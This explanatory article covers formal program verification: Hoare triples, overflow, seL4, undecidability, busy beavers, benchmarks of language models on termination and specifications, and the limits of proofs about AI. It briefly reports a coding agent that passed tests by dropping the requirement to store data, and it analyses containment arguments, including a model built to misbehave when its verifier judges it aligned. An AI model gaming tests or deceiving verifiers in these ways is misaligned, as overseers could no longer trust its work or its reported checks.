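# Can advanced AI reason formally about programs and algorithms, including its own?

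## What it means to reason formally about a program

Formal verification means proving that a computer program meets a stated specification, using a proof that a machine can check. A specification is a mathematical statement of what the program must do. For example, it might require that a sorting routine return the same items in ascending order, or that an operating system never let one application read another's memory. The idea of formal verification is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces it to papers by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and C. A. R. Hoare (1969). For most of the time since then, specialists wrote the proofs, slowly and at great expense, but large language models now write many of them.

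### Algorithms, programs and running code

An algorithm is a method, such as "add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time", that is independent of any programming language. A program expresses that method in a particular language. A running implementation is a processor carrying out the machine instructions that a compiler produced from the program. Mistakes can enter at each level, so a proof about one level does not automatically hold for the next. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* already treated the correctness of the program, its compiler and the hardware as separate things to establish. He wrote that once all three were established, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

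A proof that a program returns the right answer does not show how the program computes it. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, had a language model write a small logic solver together with its correctness proofs, and found that even a complete specification of a function's results did not determine which algorithm the function used. For example, a program can add the numbers from 1 to n one by one or compute n(n+1)/2 directly, and both methods meet the same specification. Spiwack still had to read the solver's code to judge whether it was any good.

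A person or a language model can predict what code will do by reading it. The prediction may well be right, but reading the code doesn't rule out error. A programmer can also test the code by running it on chosen inputs and looking at the results. Hoare wrote that programmers usually come to believe a program will always work after it has worked in a reasonably wide variety of cases. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, including inputs nobody thought to test.

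The gap between testing and proof matters more when the code is written by a machine that has been pushed to pass the tests. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed the tests. A proof would have exposed this only if the specification had required storage, and incomplete specifications are a separate problem.

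### Triples, invariants and termination

Proving anything about a program requires a formal semantics for its language, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. Hoare's rule for assignment, for example, covers the instruction x := f, which stores the value of f in x. The rule works backwards from what should be true after the instruction runs. For a statement about x to be true afterwards, the same statement with f in place of x must be true beforehand. If x ≤ 10 is to hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 ≤ 10 must hold before it, so x must be at most 9.

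The standard way to state a claim about a whole program is the Hoare triple, which textbooks now write as {P} Q {R}. It means that if the precondition P is true of the variables when the program Q starts, and Q finishes, then the postcondition R is true of them at the end. A program that runs forever therefore satisfies every triple. Hoare pointed out that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes, so termination needs a separate argument.

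When the number of passes through a loop depends on the input, nobody can check them one by one. A proof instead uses an invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches a given point, here the start of each pass. If the invariant holds before the first pass and each pass preserves it, it still holds when the loop ends. To prove that the loop ends, one finds a termination measure, a whole number that never drops below zero and gets smaller on every pass.

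Take a loop that sums the numbers from 1 to n:

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The triple to prove is {n ≥ 0} Q {s = n(n+1)/2}, where Q is the five lines above and n is a whole number. The invariant is that s = i(i+1)/2 and 0 ≤ i ≤ n. In words, s holds the sum of the first i numbers, and i has not exceeded n.

*At the start.* Both s and i are 0, and 0 = 0·1/2. The precondition n ≥ 0 gives 0 ≤ i ≤ n.

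*Each pass.* Suppose the invariant holds and i < n, so the loop runs again. The body increases i by 1, then adds the new value to s. The new s is therefore i(i+1)/2 + (i+1), which equals (i+1)(i+2)/2, the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. Since i was a whole number below n, i + 1 is at most n, so the invariant holds again.

The loop exits only when i < n is false, so i ≥ n. The invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n. Substituting n for i in s = i(i+1)/2 gives the postcondition, s = n(n+1)/2.

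The termination measure is n − i. The invariant implies that it is never negative, and it falls by exactly 1 on each pass, so the loop ends after n passes.

The argument covers infinitely many inputs in a few lines. It is also false of most real computers.

### The same loop on a 32-bit machine

Suppose s is a signed 32-bit integer, a very common type, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. The sum fits when n = 65,535, where it is 2,147,450,880, but is too large when n = 65,536, where it is 2,147,516,416. Tests with n = 10, 1,000 and 50,000 would all pass.

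What happens at 65,536 depends on how the machine handles overflow, and Hoare distinguished three treatments. Under "modulo" arithmetic the number wraps around, so on a signed 32-bit machine s ends up as −2,147,450,880. Under a "firm boundary" s stays at the maximum, 2,147,483,647. Under the "strict" treatment the operation has no result and the program never completes. The triple still holds in the strict case because it applies only if the program finishes, but the termination argument fails.

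The algebra is correct, but the proof used addition on unbounded integers, and the processor's addition agrees with that only up to a limit. A proof is always relative to a model of the machine, and this one used the wrong model. The direct formula fails even sooner on the same machine, because the product n(n+1) exceeds the limit at n = 46,341, even though the final result, half that product, would still fit.

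Hoare's remedy was to make any assumption about the machine an explicit precondition. Adding n ≤ 65,535 to the triple is enough here. Modern tools require something similar. In *Recursive exec and proof functions, proofs by induction*, part of the guide to Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, the tool rejects a function that computes this sum, warning of possible overflow, until the programmer adds a precondition that the result fits. (The guide uses unsigned 32-bit integers, so the first failure would come at n = 92,682.) The loop version in Verus' *Putting It All Together* requires one more step, which a person would hardly notice. The precondition bounds only the final total, but the machine has to store every partial sum. The programmer therefore also proves, by induction, that these sums never decrease, so if the last one fits, they all do.

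A teaching example from RISC, an institute for symbolic computation in Linz, handles overflow differently. It defines the result type to be large enough to hold N(N+1)/2, where N is the largest permitted input. Overflow therefore cannot occur in the model, but whoever builds the real program has to make sure that the real type is as large.

### Two families of tools

Nobody verifies large programs on paper. The tools fall roughly into two families, with a good deal of traffic between them.

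Automatic verifiers include Dafny, Verus and SPARK, a toolset for the language Ada. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the code itself. The University of Maryland explains to its students that Dafny requires an invariant and a termination measure for a loop because checking a single pass would prove nothing about the others. From these annotations the tool works out the statements that must be true, which for the loop above are essentially the four steps of the proof. It passes the negation of each statement to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Any such values would be a counterexample, so if the solver establishes that none exist, the statement holds. This takes much of the labour out of proof, but it can be fragile. Leonardo de Moura, who created the widely used solver Z3, started Lean in 2013; according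 to the developers of Lean, solver-based proofs of whole programs had turned out to be too brittle, because minor edits to the code could break them.

Lean belongs to the other family, the proof assistants, along with Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL4. In a proof assistant, the user states a theorem, which can be anything that mathematics can express, and builds the proof step by step with commands that range from "use induction on n" to small automatic searches. Spiwack places the two approaches on a spectrum. On this view, full automation limits which properties a tool can prove and which programs it can handle, while a proof assistant removes those limits but leaves the user to build the proof.

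In both families, finding a proof is hard, but checking one is routine. In the summation example, the hard part was finding s = i(i+1)/2, and the rest was school algebra. A large program may need hundreds of invariants, and no general method can produce them for every program, just as no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. A proof checker only has to confirm that each step of a finished proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, De Moura said that Lean is a big piece of software, but that trusting a result requires trusting only the small part that checks proofs. One also has to trust some things besides the checker, known as the trusted base. Language models suit this work despite their errors because the checker rejects a bad proof regardless of who or what wrote it, so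 wrong guesses waste only time and money.

### What proofs cost before AI

The usual example of how much work formal verification takes is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in Isabelle that the kernel's C code behaves as an abstract specification requires for every input. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it returns, provided that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware are correct. The team first had to write a formal semantics for a large subset of C.

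| | seL4 in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Lines of C | 8,700, of which 7,500 verified |
| Lines of Isabelle proof | 200,000 |
| Building the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving it correct | about 20 person-years |

The count of verified lines comes from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and the other figures come from Klein and colleagues. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) converts them to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. A second kernel would have taken somewhat less effort, because about 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that others could reuse, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof to need only 6. Still, few projects would spend 6 person-years on a proof for a program that took 2.2 to write.

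Most of the effort went into proving invariants, which took 80% of the work in the first and larger stage of the proof. The team proved more than 150, some as simple as the statement that the idle thread is always idle. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144, many of them typos.

The other landmark is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the machine code it produces does what the source program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that it took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes independent researchers who spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert generate wrong code. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find such an error.

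These figures are now out of date. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes an AI system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

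### What "its own" can mean

An AI system that can prove things about programs can presumably prove things about its own. But "its own" may refer to very different objects, and a result about one may imply nothing about the others.

The most ordinary example of an AI's own program is the code around a language model that gives it tools and runs its actions, often called the harness. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had the model Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Anthropic's models, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Logically, the harness is a program like any other, and the proofs would be the same if a different model wrote them. As with other programs, Tolmach and Klaus note, when a model rewrites the code in Lean by hand, the proofs are about the model's interpretation of the code, which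 may have lost an error path.

An AI system may also reason about its own proof checker, the program that determines whether its proofs are valid. De Moura told Lorica that two of Lean's checkers have been verified. The specification, that a checker accept only valid proofs, is clear enough, but the proof that a checker meets it must be done in some logical system, and there are limits to what such a system can prove about its own reliability.

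A system may also reason about its own decisions. An agent might choose between actions by looking for proofs about what would follow from each. It may then reason about which action it will choose, which depends on the outcome of that same reasoning. The summation loop involves no such circularity, because it behaves the same way whatever anyone proves about it.

A successor is a rewritten or newly built version of an agent that will act in the agent's place. Trusting a successor is difficult because the agent has to approve conclusions that the successor has not yet reached, based on proofs that the agent has not seen.

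Finally, a neural network's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what the network computes. A network is a finite program, and one can define its arithmetic, including overflow and rounding, as exactly as that of any loop. Proving properties of a network is difficult partly because it may have billions of weights, none of which comes with an invariant. It is also difficult because a postcondition such as "the answer is honest" has no agreed mathematical form, so many of the properties people care about most cannot yet be stated as theorems.

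## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, though people sometimes take it to rule out most such proofs. The summation loop above, for example, has a complete proof that fits on half a page.

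The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody had written such an algorithm, H. Given the text of a program P and an input x, H always finishes, and it returns "halts" or "runs forever", whichever is true of P on x. With H in hand, one can write another program:

```
D(P):
    if H(P, P) = "halts" then loop forever
    else stop
```

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H returns "halts" for this run and stops if H returns "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

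Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property of the outputs a program gives for its inputs, such as always returning a sorted list, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

To see why, suppose an algorithm A decided such a property. Let Loop be a program that never returns anything, and suppose that Loop lacks the property. (If Loop has it, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Let Q be a program that has the property. For any program P and input x, we can write a program R that runs P on x, discards the result, and then runs Q on R's own input. If P halts on x, R computes the same thing as Q and has the property. If P runs forever, R never returns anything, like Loop, and lacks it. Running A on R would therefore determine whether P halts on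 x, which no algorithm can do in general.

The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, but it does apply to most of what verification tools look for. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) list memory safety and the equivalence of two programs among the undecidable questions.

### All programs and any one program

Turing proved that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. But for any one program and input, either the algorithm that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "runs forever" gives the right answer. Knowing which one is right takes a proof, which may be very short, as it is for the summation loop.

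If a program halts, a complete record of its run proves that it halts. No finite record of a run shows that a program will never halt, so someone has to find a reason why it won't, such as an invariant that keeps the exit condition false.

In a proof system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proofs are finite strings of symbols. A computer can therefore generate all strings in order of length and keep the ones that pass the proof checker. It will eventually list each program that the system can prove to halt, to run forever, or to meet a given specification. But if a program has not appeared yet, there is no general way to tell whether it ever will.

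This enumeration also shows that every sound system, meaning one that proves only true statements, misses some true facts about non-termination. If a sound system could prove all of them, one could decide whether P halts on x by running P on x while searching for a proof that it runs forever. Either P would halt or the search would find a proof, but not both, so this procedure would be the impossible algorithm H. A stronger sound system can prove some of the missing facts, but by the same argument it misses others.

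No algorithm can compute, from a program's length, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof of halting. Such a limit would let us solve the halting problem by searching all proofs up to that length and, if none showed that the program halts, concluding that it runs forever. So for some short programs that halt, even the shortest proof of halting is extremely long.

### Small programs that are hard to settle

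The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. It is true if and only if, for every whole number n above 1, the divisors of n add up to less than h + eʰ ln h, where h is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the bound is about 28.32.

A short program can test a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, with enough precision, and stop at the first failure. It halts if and only if the hypothesis is false, but running it could never show that it runs forever. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean and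 that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. So the program runs forever. Before the proof, no one knew whether it would halt, but the question was not undecidable, because that term applies only to questions about infinitely many programs.

There are other programs whose behaviour a particular proof system cannot settle, and researchers compete to find the smallest. They measure size by the number of states in a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules, with one row for each state. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the record for ZFC as a machine with 215 states, which Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October 2026 and formalised in Rocq with Claude's help.

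Machines of this kind generate every proof in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halt if they find a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, they never halt, but ZF cannot prove this because, by Gödel's second theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom of choice does not help, because whenever ZFC can prove that a machine runs forever, ZF can too. Someone who accepts stronger axioms can easily prove that these machines never halt.

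In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle. It had 7,910 states and relied on a statement about graphs from the work of the mathematician Harvey Friedman, rather than searching for a proof that 0 = 1. By August 2025, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states. In October 2026, the record fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and 215, and the last three machines came with Rocq formalisations made with AI. (A 192-state machine followed in November, but it does not count towards the ZFC record because it tests the consistency of a different set theory, New Foundations (theHigherGeometer, 2026).) Mathematicians have determined which machines with up to five states halt, so the smallest machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states.

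Some machines are hard to analyze even though nobody designed them to be. In the busy beaver game, which Quanta Magazine (2025) traces to the mathematician Tibor Radó in 1962, players look for the machine with a given number of states that runs longest before halting. To be certain of the answer, they must determine whether each machine of that size halts. For one six-state machine, called Antihydra, this depends on a problem like the Collatz conjecture, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. That conjecture concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The other six-state machines are gradually being settled. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reported in August that fewer than 1,000 remained, after players had settled 65 that month. In September, BusyBeaverWiki attributed a further rise in solved machines largely to AI solvers.

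A formal system can sometimes prove that a program halts on each particular input but cannot prove the general statement that it halts on every input. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) gives five lines of Python that compute the Laver function, whose first values are 0, 1, 2 and 4. The next value is too large for any computer to store. Renrui Qi proved that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove that this program halts on every input, and the FrenzyMath team formalised his proof in Lean. The proof assumes I3, one of the strongest axioms that set theorists study. I3 also implies that the program always halts.

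Ordinary software is rarely like this. A programmer who writes a loop usually has some reason to expect it to end, and a proof that it ends mostly consists of writing that reason down.

### Questions with a step limit

Whether a program halts within a million steps is decidable, because one can run it for that many steps and check. In principle, the same method solves the halting problem for real computers. A machine with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so if it runs without outside input for more than 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever.

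Answering these questions can take an impractical amount of computation, since a machine with just 300 bits of memory has more states than the observable universe has atoms. Adding a step counter to the program D above shows that no method can answer every question of this kind much faster than by running the program.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) is pessimistic about engineering, concluding that checking one computer takes a much bigger computer, checking that one takes a bigger one still, and so on. The paper makes a similar calculation for neural networks. A feed-forward network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so one could check its answer to every possible input, but an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, or about 10^236 for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels.

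These figures are for exhaustive search. The invariant for the summation loop covered every n without testing any of them, and its proof would not get longer on a machine with more memory. We can't determine whether a large neural network has invariants that useful by counting its inputs.

### Ways round the theorems

One option is to write in a language in which every program halts. Such a language might allow only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start, and recursion only on smaller arguments. Lean and Rocq require a termination argument of this kind for functions that appear in proofs. Some programs that always halt cannot be written in such a language, including the language's own interpreter. If the interpreter could be written in it, so could a program that takes the text of any program in the language, runs that program on its own text and adds 1 to the result. Given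 its own text, this program would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns.

Even when a program is guaranteed to halt, other questions about it can also remain open. A function that tests the Riemann inequality for a single n always halts, but it returns "true" for every n if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The theorems also allow a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" and is otherwise always right. Turing's proof applies to an algorithm that always finishes with a correct yes or no. Given the program D, this verifier answers "unknown". Dafny and Verus work roughly like this. They reject a function that they cannot prove correct, even if it is correct, and the programmer then has to supply a better invariant or simpler code.

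For new software, the most useful approach is often to write the code and its proof together. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, including ones designed to be hard to analyze, but programmers can choose which program to write. There are endless correct sorting routines, for example, so a programmer who needs one can avoid any whose correctness depends on an open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. If a proof gets stuck, the programmer can change the code. A buyer can require the proof with the program and then only has to check it, which is decidable.

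### How well language models judge termination

Language models are well suited to guessing, and a verifier that may answer "unknown" can use their guesses. Sultan and colleagues tested how good these guesses are by giving five models 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, an annual competition for verification tools. About two thirds of the programs halt on all inputs. For each program, the model could answer that it always halts, that it sometimes runs forever, or "unknown".

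A model that predicted an infinite run also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states with a cycle in it that describes the run. A separate tool, UAutomizer, checked each witness with an SMT solver. The competition's scoring punishes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "runs forever", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "runs forever", invalid witness | 0 |
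| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "runs forever" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

With penalties this large, a model's score depends heavily on when it abstains. Sultan and colleagues generated 20 answers per program and drew 10 at random. If all the drawn answers that gave a verdict agreed, they kept that verdict. Otherwise they recorded "unknown". This rule raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895, and that of GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, from −5,145 to 546.

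| Model | Score with the agreement rule | Programs left "unknown" | Valid witnesses among correct "runs forever" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind only PROTON, a specialised tool. But well over half of their correct "runs forever" verdicts came without a valid witness. The failed witnesses were mostly well-formed graphs that described impossible runs. The scores also flatter the models somewhat, because the rules give full marks for a correct "terminates" with no proof at all. (PROTON is not purely a prover either, and falls back on high-confidence checks when it has to judge that a program terminates.)

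Some of the gap may come from the format. On 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues asked instead for a logical condition on the inputs, such as "x < 0 and y = 0", that describes exactly when the program runs forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the condition right on the first attempt 87% of the time, compared with 80% for graphs on the same programs. On another 40 programs, whose conditions involved products and squares, it scored 76.7%. Program length is probably a large part of the problem, since even the graphs were mostly right on short programs. Scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors clustered in programs with several threads.

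CWM, by comparison, was trained with a focus on what code does when it runs. The Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, trained this 32-billion-parameter model partly on recorded runs of more than 120 million Python functions, with the values of the local variables after each line. According to Sultan and colleagues, CWM had done well on an earlier termination test, which used simplified Python functions translated from SV-COMP and another collection. It finished well behind GPT-5 on the full C programs, which were harder. Predicting the next step of a run is useful practice, but a proof of termination must rule out every infinite run, including those that no trace could record.

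These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models helped write the Rocq proofs for the last three record machines of October 2026, so a model's failure to justify a verdict in this experiment is weak evidence of what current models can prove with a proof assistant.

### Does undecidability make advanced AI uncontainable?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued that it does. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021. The argument runs as follows:

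1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which includes the state of the world.
2. To contain the machine is to let it act when R would not harm humans on input D, and to stop it when R would. This takes a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes with the right answer.
3. No procedure does this for every R and D. Given any Turing machine T and input I, write a program that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out some harmful act. It harms people if and only if T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem.
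4. A superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and it has at least one harmful act available.
5. Therefore nobody can compute whether it will do harm, and containment is impossible.

The third step is a correct theorem, but the conclusion does not follow from it alone. A laptop can also simulate any Turing machine, up to the limits of its memory, and many facts about laptops are still provable. The seL4 kernel runs whatever applications its users install, and no algorithm can tell in general whether those applications halt. Klein and colleagues nevertheless proved that every call to the kernel returns. Their proof holds whatever the applications do, so they did not have to analyse them. The conclusion would follow only if the superintelligent machine ran arbitrary programs and then did harm when they finished, with nothing in between to stop it.

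The definition of containment also requires more than safety, because the guard must permit every harmless action as well as stop every harmful one. A guard that blocks whatever it cannot show to be safe is computable. It will block some harmless actions, perhaps so many that the machine is useless, but the number depends on the machine and the guard, and the halting theorem gives no estimate of it.

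Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated an appeal to formal verification and replied that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. The point about languages was already doubtful in 2016, since the verified seL4 kernel is written mostly in C, and Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries make it more doubtful. The point about the world is stronger, because a proof that a machine will not harm people needs a mathematical account of harm and of the machine's surroundings. But that difficulty has nothing to do with undecidability, and Alfonseca and colleagues set it aside at the start of their argument by supposing that somebody has already written down a perfect set of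 control strategies.

They also used busy beavers to illustrate how hard containment would be. At the time, about 40 five-state machines were believed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. The Rocq proof has since settled all of them, though a general algorithm for busy beavers remains impossible.

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that developers can still build AI models proven to have a desired property. In their version of the theorem, a verifier tries to decide whether any given AI model is aligned, meaning that a judge function approves its output for every input. An adversary could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned", so no verifier is right about every model. But a developer can start with a finite set of components and operations that have been proven to preserve the desired property, and everything built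 from them will have it too.

Their simplest construction puts the judge inside the system. The judge checks each finished output before it leaves the system, and if the output fails, the system returns a safe substitute. Nobody has to predict what the model will do, but the model does have to finish, which is why Melo and colleagues require halting. A language model could in principle generate text forever, so developers cap the length of its output. An agent that calls the model in a loop may run forever even if each call ends, so it needs its own step counter.

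Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed maximum size, although the check may take far too much computation to carry out. It is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. For any program P and input x, one can write a function that takes a number n, runs P on x for n steps, and returns whether P has halted by then. Every such function always halts, but an algorithm that could determine whether any given one returns "no" for every n would solve the halting problem. They acknowledge that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. Their judge evaluates one output at a time, so outputs that each pass could still do damage together, unless the judge also evaluates the whole series. They consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty.

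## Specifications: saying what a program should do

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what anyone wanted. For example, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program can meet it by always returning an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

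The corrected specification also requires that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If it required only that the same values appear in both lists, a program could satisfy it by turning 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2.

### Wrong, incomplete and vacuous specifications

A specification is adequate if the programs that meet it are exactly the ones that do what its author intended. It is incomplete if its requirements are all correct but a needed one is missing, as in the sorting example. Frontier models make this mistake too. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.3 Codex had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor, it required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6 even though both are divisible by 3.

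A specification is wrong if it requires something the author did not want. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example in Lean in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. The example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Anyone who tries to prove it will fail, and will probably discover the mistake.

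A vacuous specification requires nothing, so every program meets it. This happens when the postcondition is always true, or when no input satisfies the precondition. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case from the benchmark FaithformBench in which a model had to formalise a deliberately faulty step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible, and Lean can prove the false conclusion from it.

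A proof attempt reveals when a specification requires too much, because a correct program fails to meet it. If the specification requires too little, the proof gets easier, so the attempt doesn't reveal the fault.

(Researchers often call the two halves of adequacy "soundness" and "completeness", but they disagree about which is which. In some papers a sound specification is one that correct programs can meet, and in others it is one that is at least as strict as a trusted reference.)

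### How well models write specifications

The share of programs that a verifier accepts is a poor measure of how good their specifications are. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved some properties of these programs, such as termination, but nothing about whether their answers were right. The method's prompt included an example without a postcondition, so the result is stronger evidence against the acceptance rate as a measure than against the model.

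*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted, with specifications written by older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Only 42.3% passed three further checks: for vacuity, on examples, and against a reference specification. Only 104 specifications were outright vacuous. More than half of the flagged programs failed only because Verus could not prove that their specification matched the reference, so some of them may be correct. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 suspicious references out of 762 and found likely defects in 36.

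*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing Rocq specifications for the HumanEval exercises. To pass, a specification had to accept every correct example, about 756 per exercise, and reject ten wrong outputs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, passing on 28.05% of the exercises, followed by GPT-5 with 15.24%.

These scores probably understate the models' ability. Gemini also had to prove that each specification accepted the examples, and it did so for only 30.49% of the expert-written specifications. So its own specifications scored nearly as well as the experts'. About a fifth of its attempts failed because they were not valid Rocq. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is even weaker evidence about current ones.

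### SWE-Proof

These exercises are small and clearly described. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) formalised 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects. In one, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie within the plot's limits, and each of the four sides to have at least one point on it. The second requirement rules out an enormous, mostly blank plot.

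For each issue, AI agents wrote a specification, a correct program and a proof. They modelled only the code that the fix changes. In the proof, they represented the existing functions that this code calls as axioms, and they tested those axioms against the real functions on many inputs.

Ma and colleagues then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8 under several conditions. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

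| What the agent had | Passed hidden tests | Passed hidden tests and a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| The issue and a verifier, writing its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| The places to edit | 88.2% | not measured |
| The places to edit and a verifier, writing its own specification | not measured | 89.6–92.0% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |
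| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% |

In the first and last rows, the stricter check was an audit in which other models searched for inputs where the agent's patch and the official fix behaved differently. They found such inputs for 26.8% of the 500 issues. Only 85% of the patches passed the tests, so this is nearly a third of the passing patches, though Ma and colleagues describe it as about a quarter. Some of the differences may be in behaviour that the issue did not specify.

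A correct formal specification raised the share of resolved issues from 85% to 95%. Part of the gain came from learning where to edit, but the specification added about 7 points beyond that. The people who wrote the specification had seen the official fix and the hidden tests, though they screened it for giveaways. The experiment therefore shows how much a good specification helps, but not whether anyone could have written it without that information.

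The English specification did even better on the tests but lost 17.8 points in the audit. The comparison with the formal specifications is not quite fair, because their stricter check was a proof, which cannot detect faults in behaviour that the specification omits.

An agent that wrote its own specification from the issue alone gained nothing. When Ma and colleagues had the model write specifications as a separate task, only 56% passed an audit by other models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only some of the functions that the issue affected. The agent did somewhat better with its own specification once it knew where to edit, perhaps because it then knew which functions to cover.

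### Ways to check a specification

Examples can test whether a specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. For the input 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject the empty list. The benchmark VeriContest automates this check by turning postconditions into runnable tests. To measure how much such examples catch, Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications they had proved equivalent to a reference. The examples exposed 81.8% of the changes, but none of the 72 that made a postcondition too strict. The correct examples were the program's own outputs, and the program still met the stricter postconditions, so these examples could not expose the changes.

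Researchers can test a specification by checking that faulty programs fail verification against it. SWE-Proof required the original faulty code to fail. Ma and colleagues also altered the correct program, for example by changing a single operator, and required nearly all of the altered versions to fail. If an altered version still verifies, the specification has probably missed something, unless the change didn't affect the program's results.

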